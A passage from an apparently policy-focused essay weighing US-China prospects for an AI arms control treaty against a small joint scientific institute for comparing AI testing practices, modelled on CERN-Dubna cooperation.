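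Relations can also deteriorate faster than an institute can be built. Within about two weeks of the Shenzhen meeting, Washington had warned American companies about the risks of doing business in China, and Beijing had accused Washington of "smearing" China and building a "technological iron curtain". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the talks to continue but considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. An institute would require much less of governments than arms control would, but its founding treaty would still need years of steady support and might need approval from the US Senate.

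The sceptic's case against a laboratory that would hold frontier models is convincing, because the companies that own them have military customers and the governments that protect them are tightening access. The case against the institute of thirty people is weaker. Two governments that already plan to compare testing practices could let their scientists do so under a written agreement, as CERN and Dubna did, and leave a treaty for later. Washington would show it was serious if it licensed even a few dozen advanced chips for an institute with Chinese staff.
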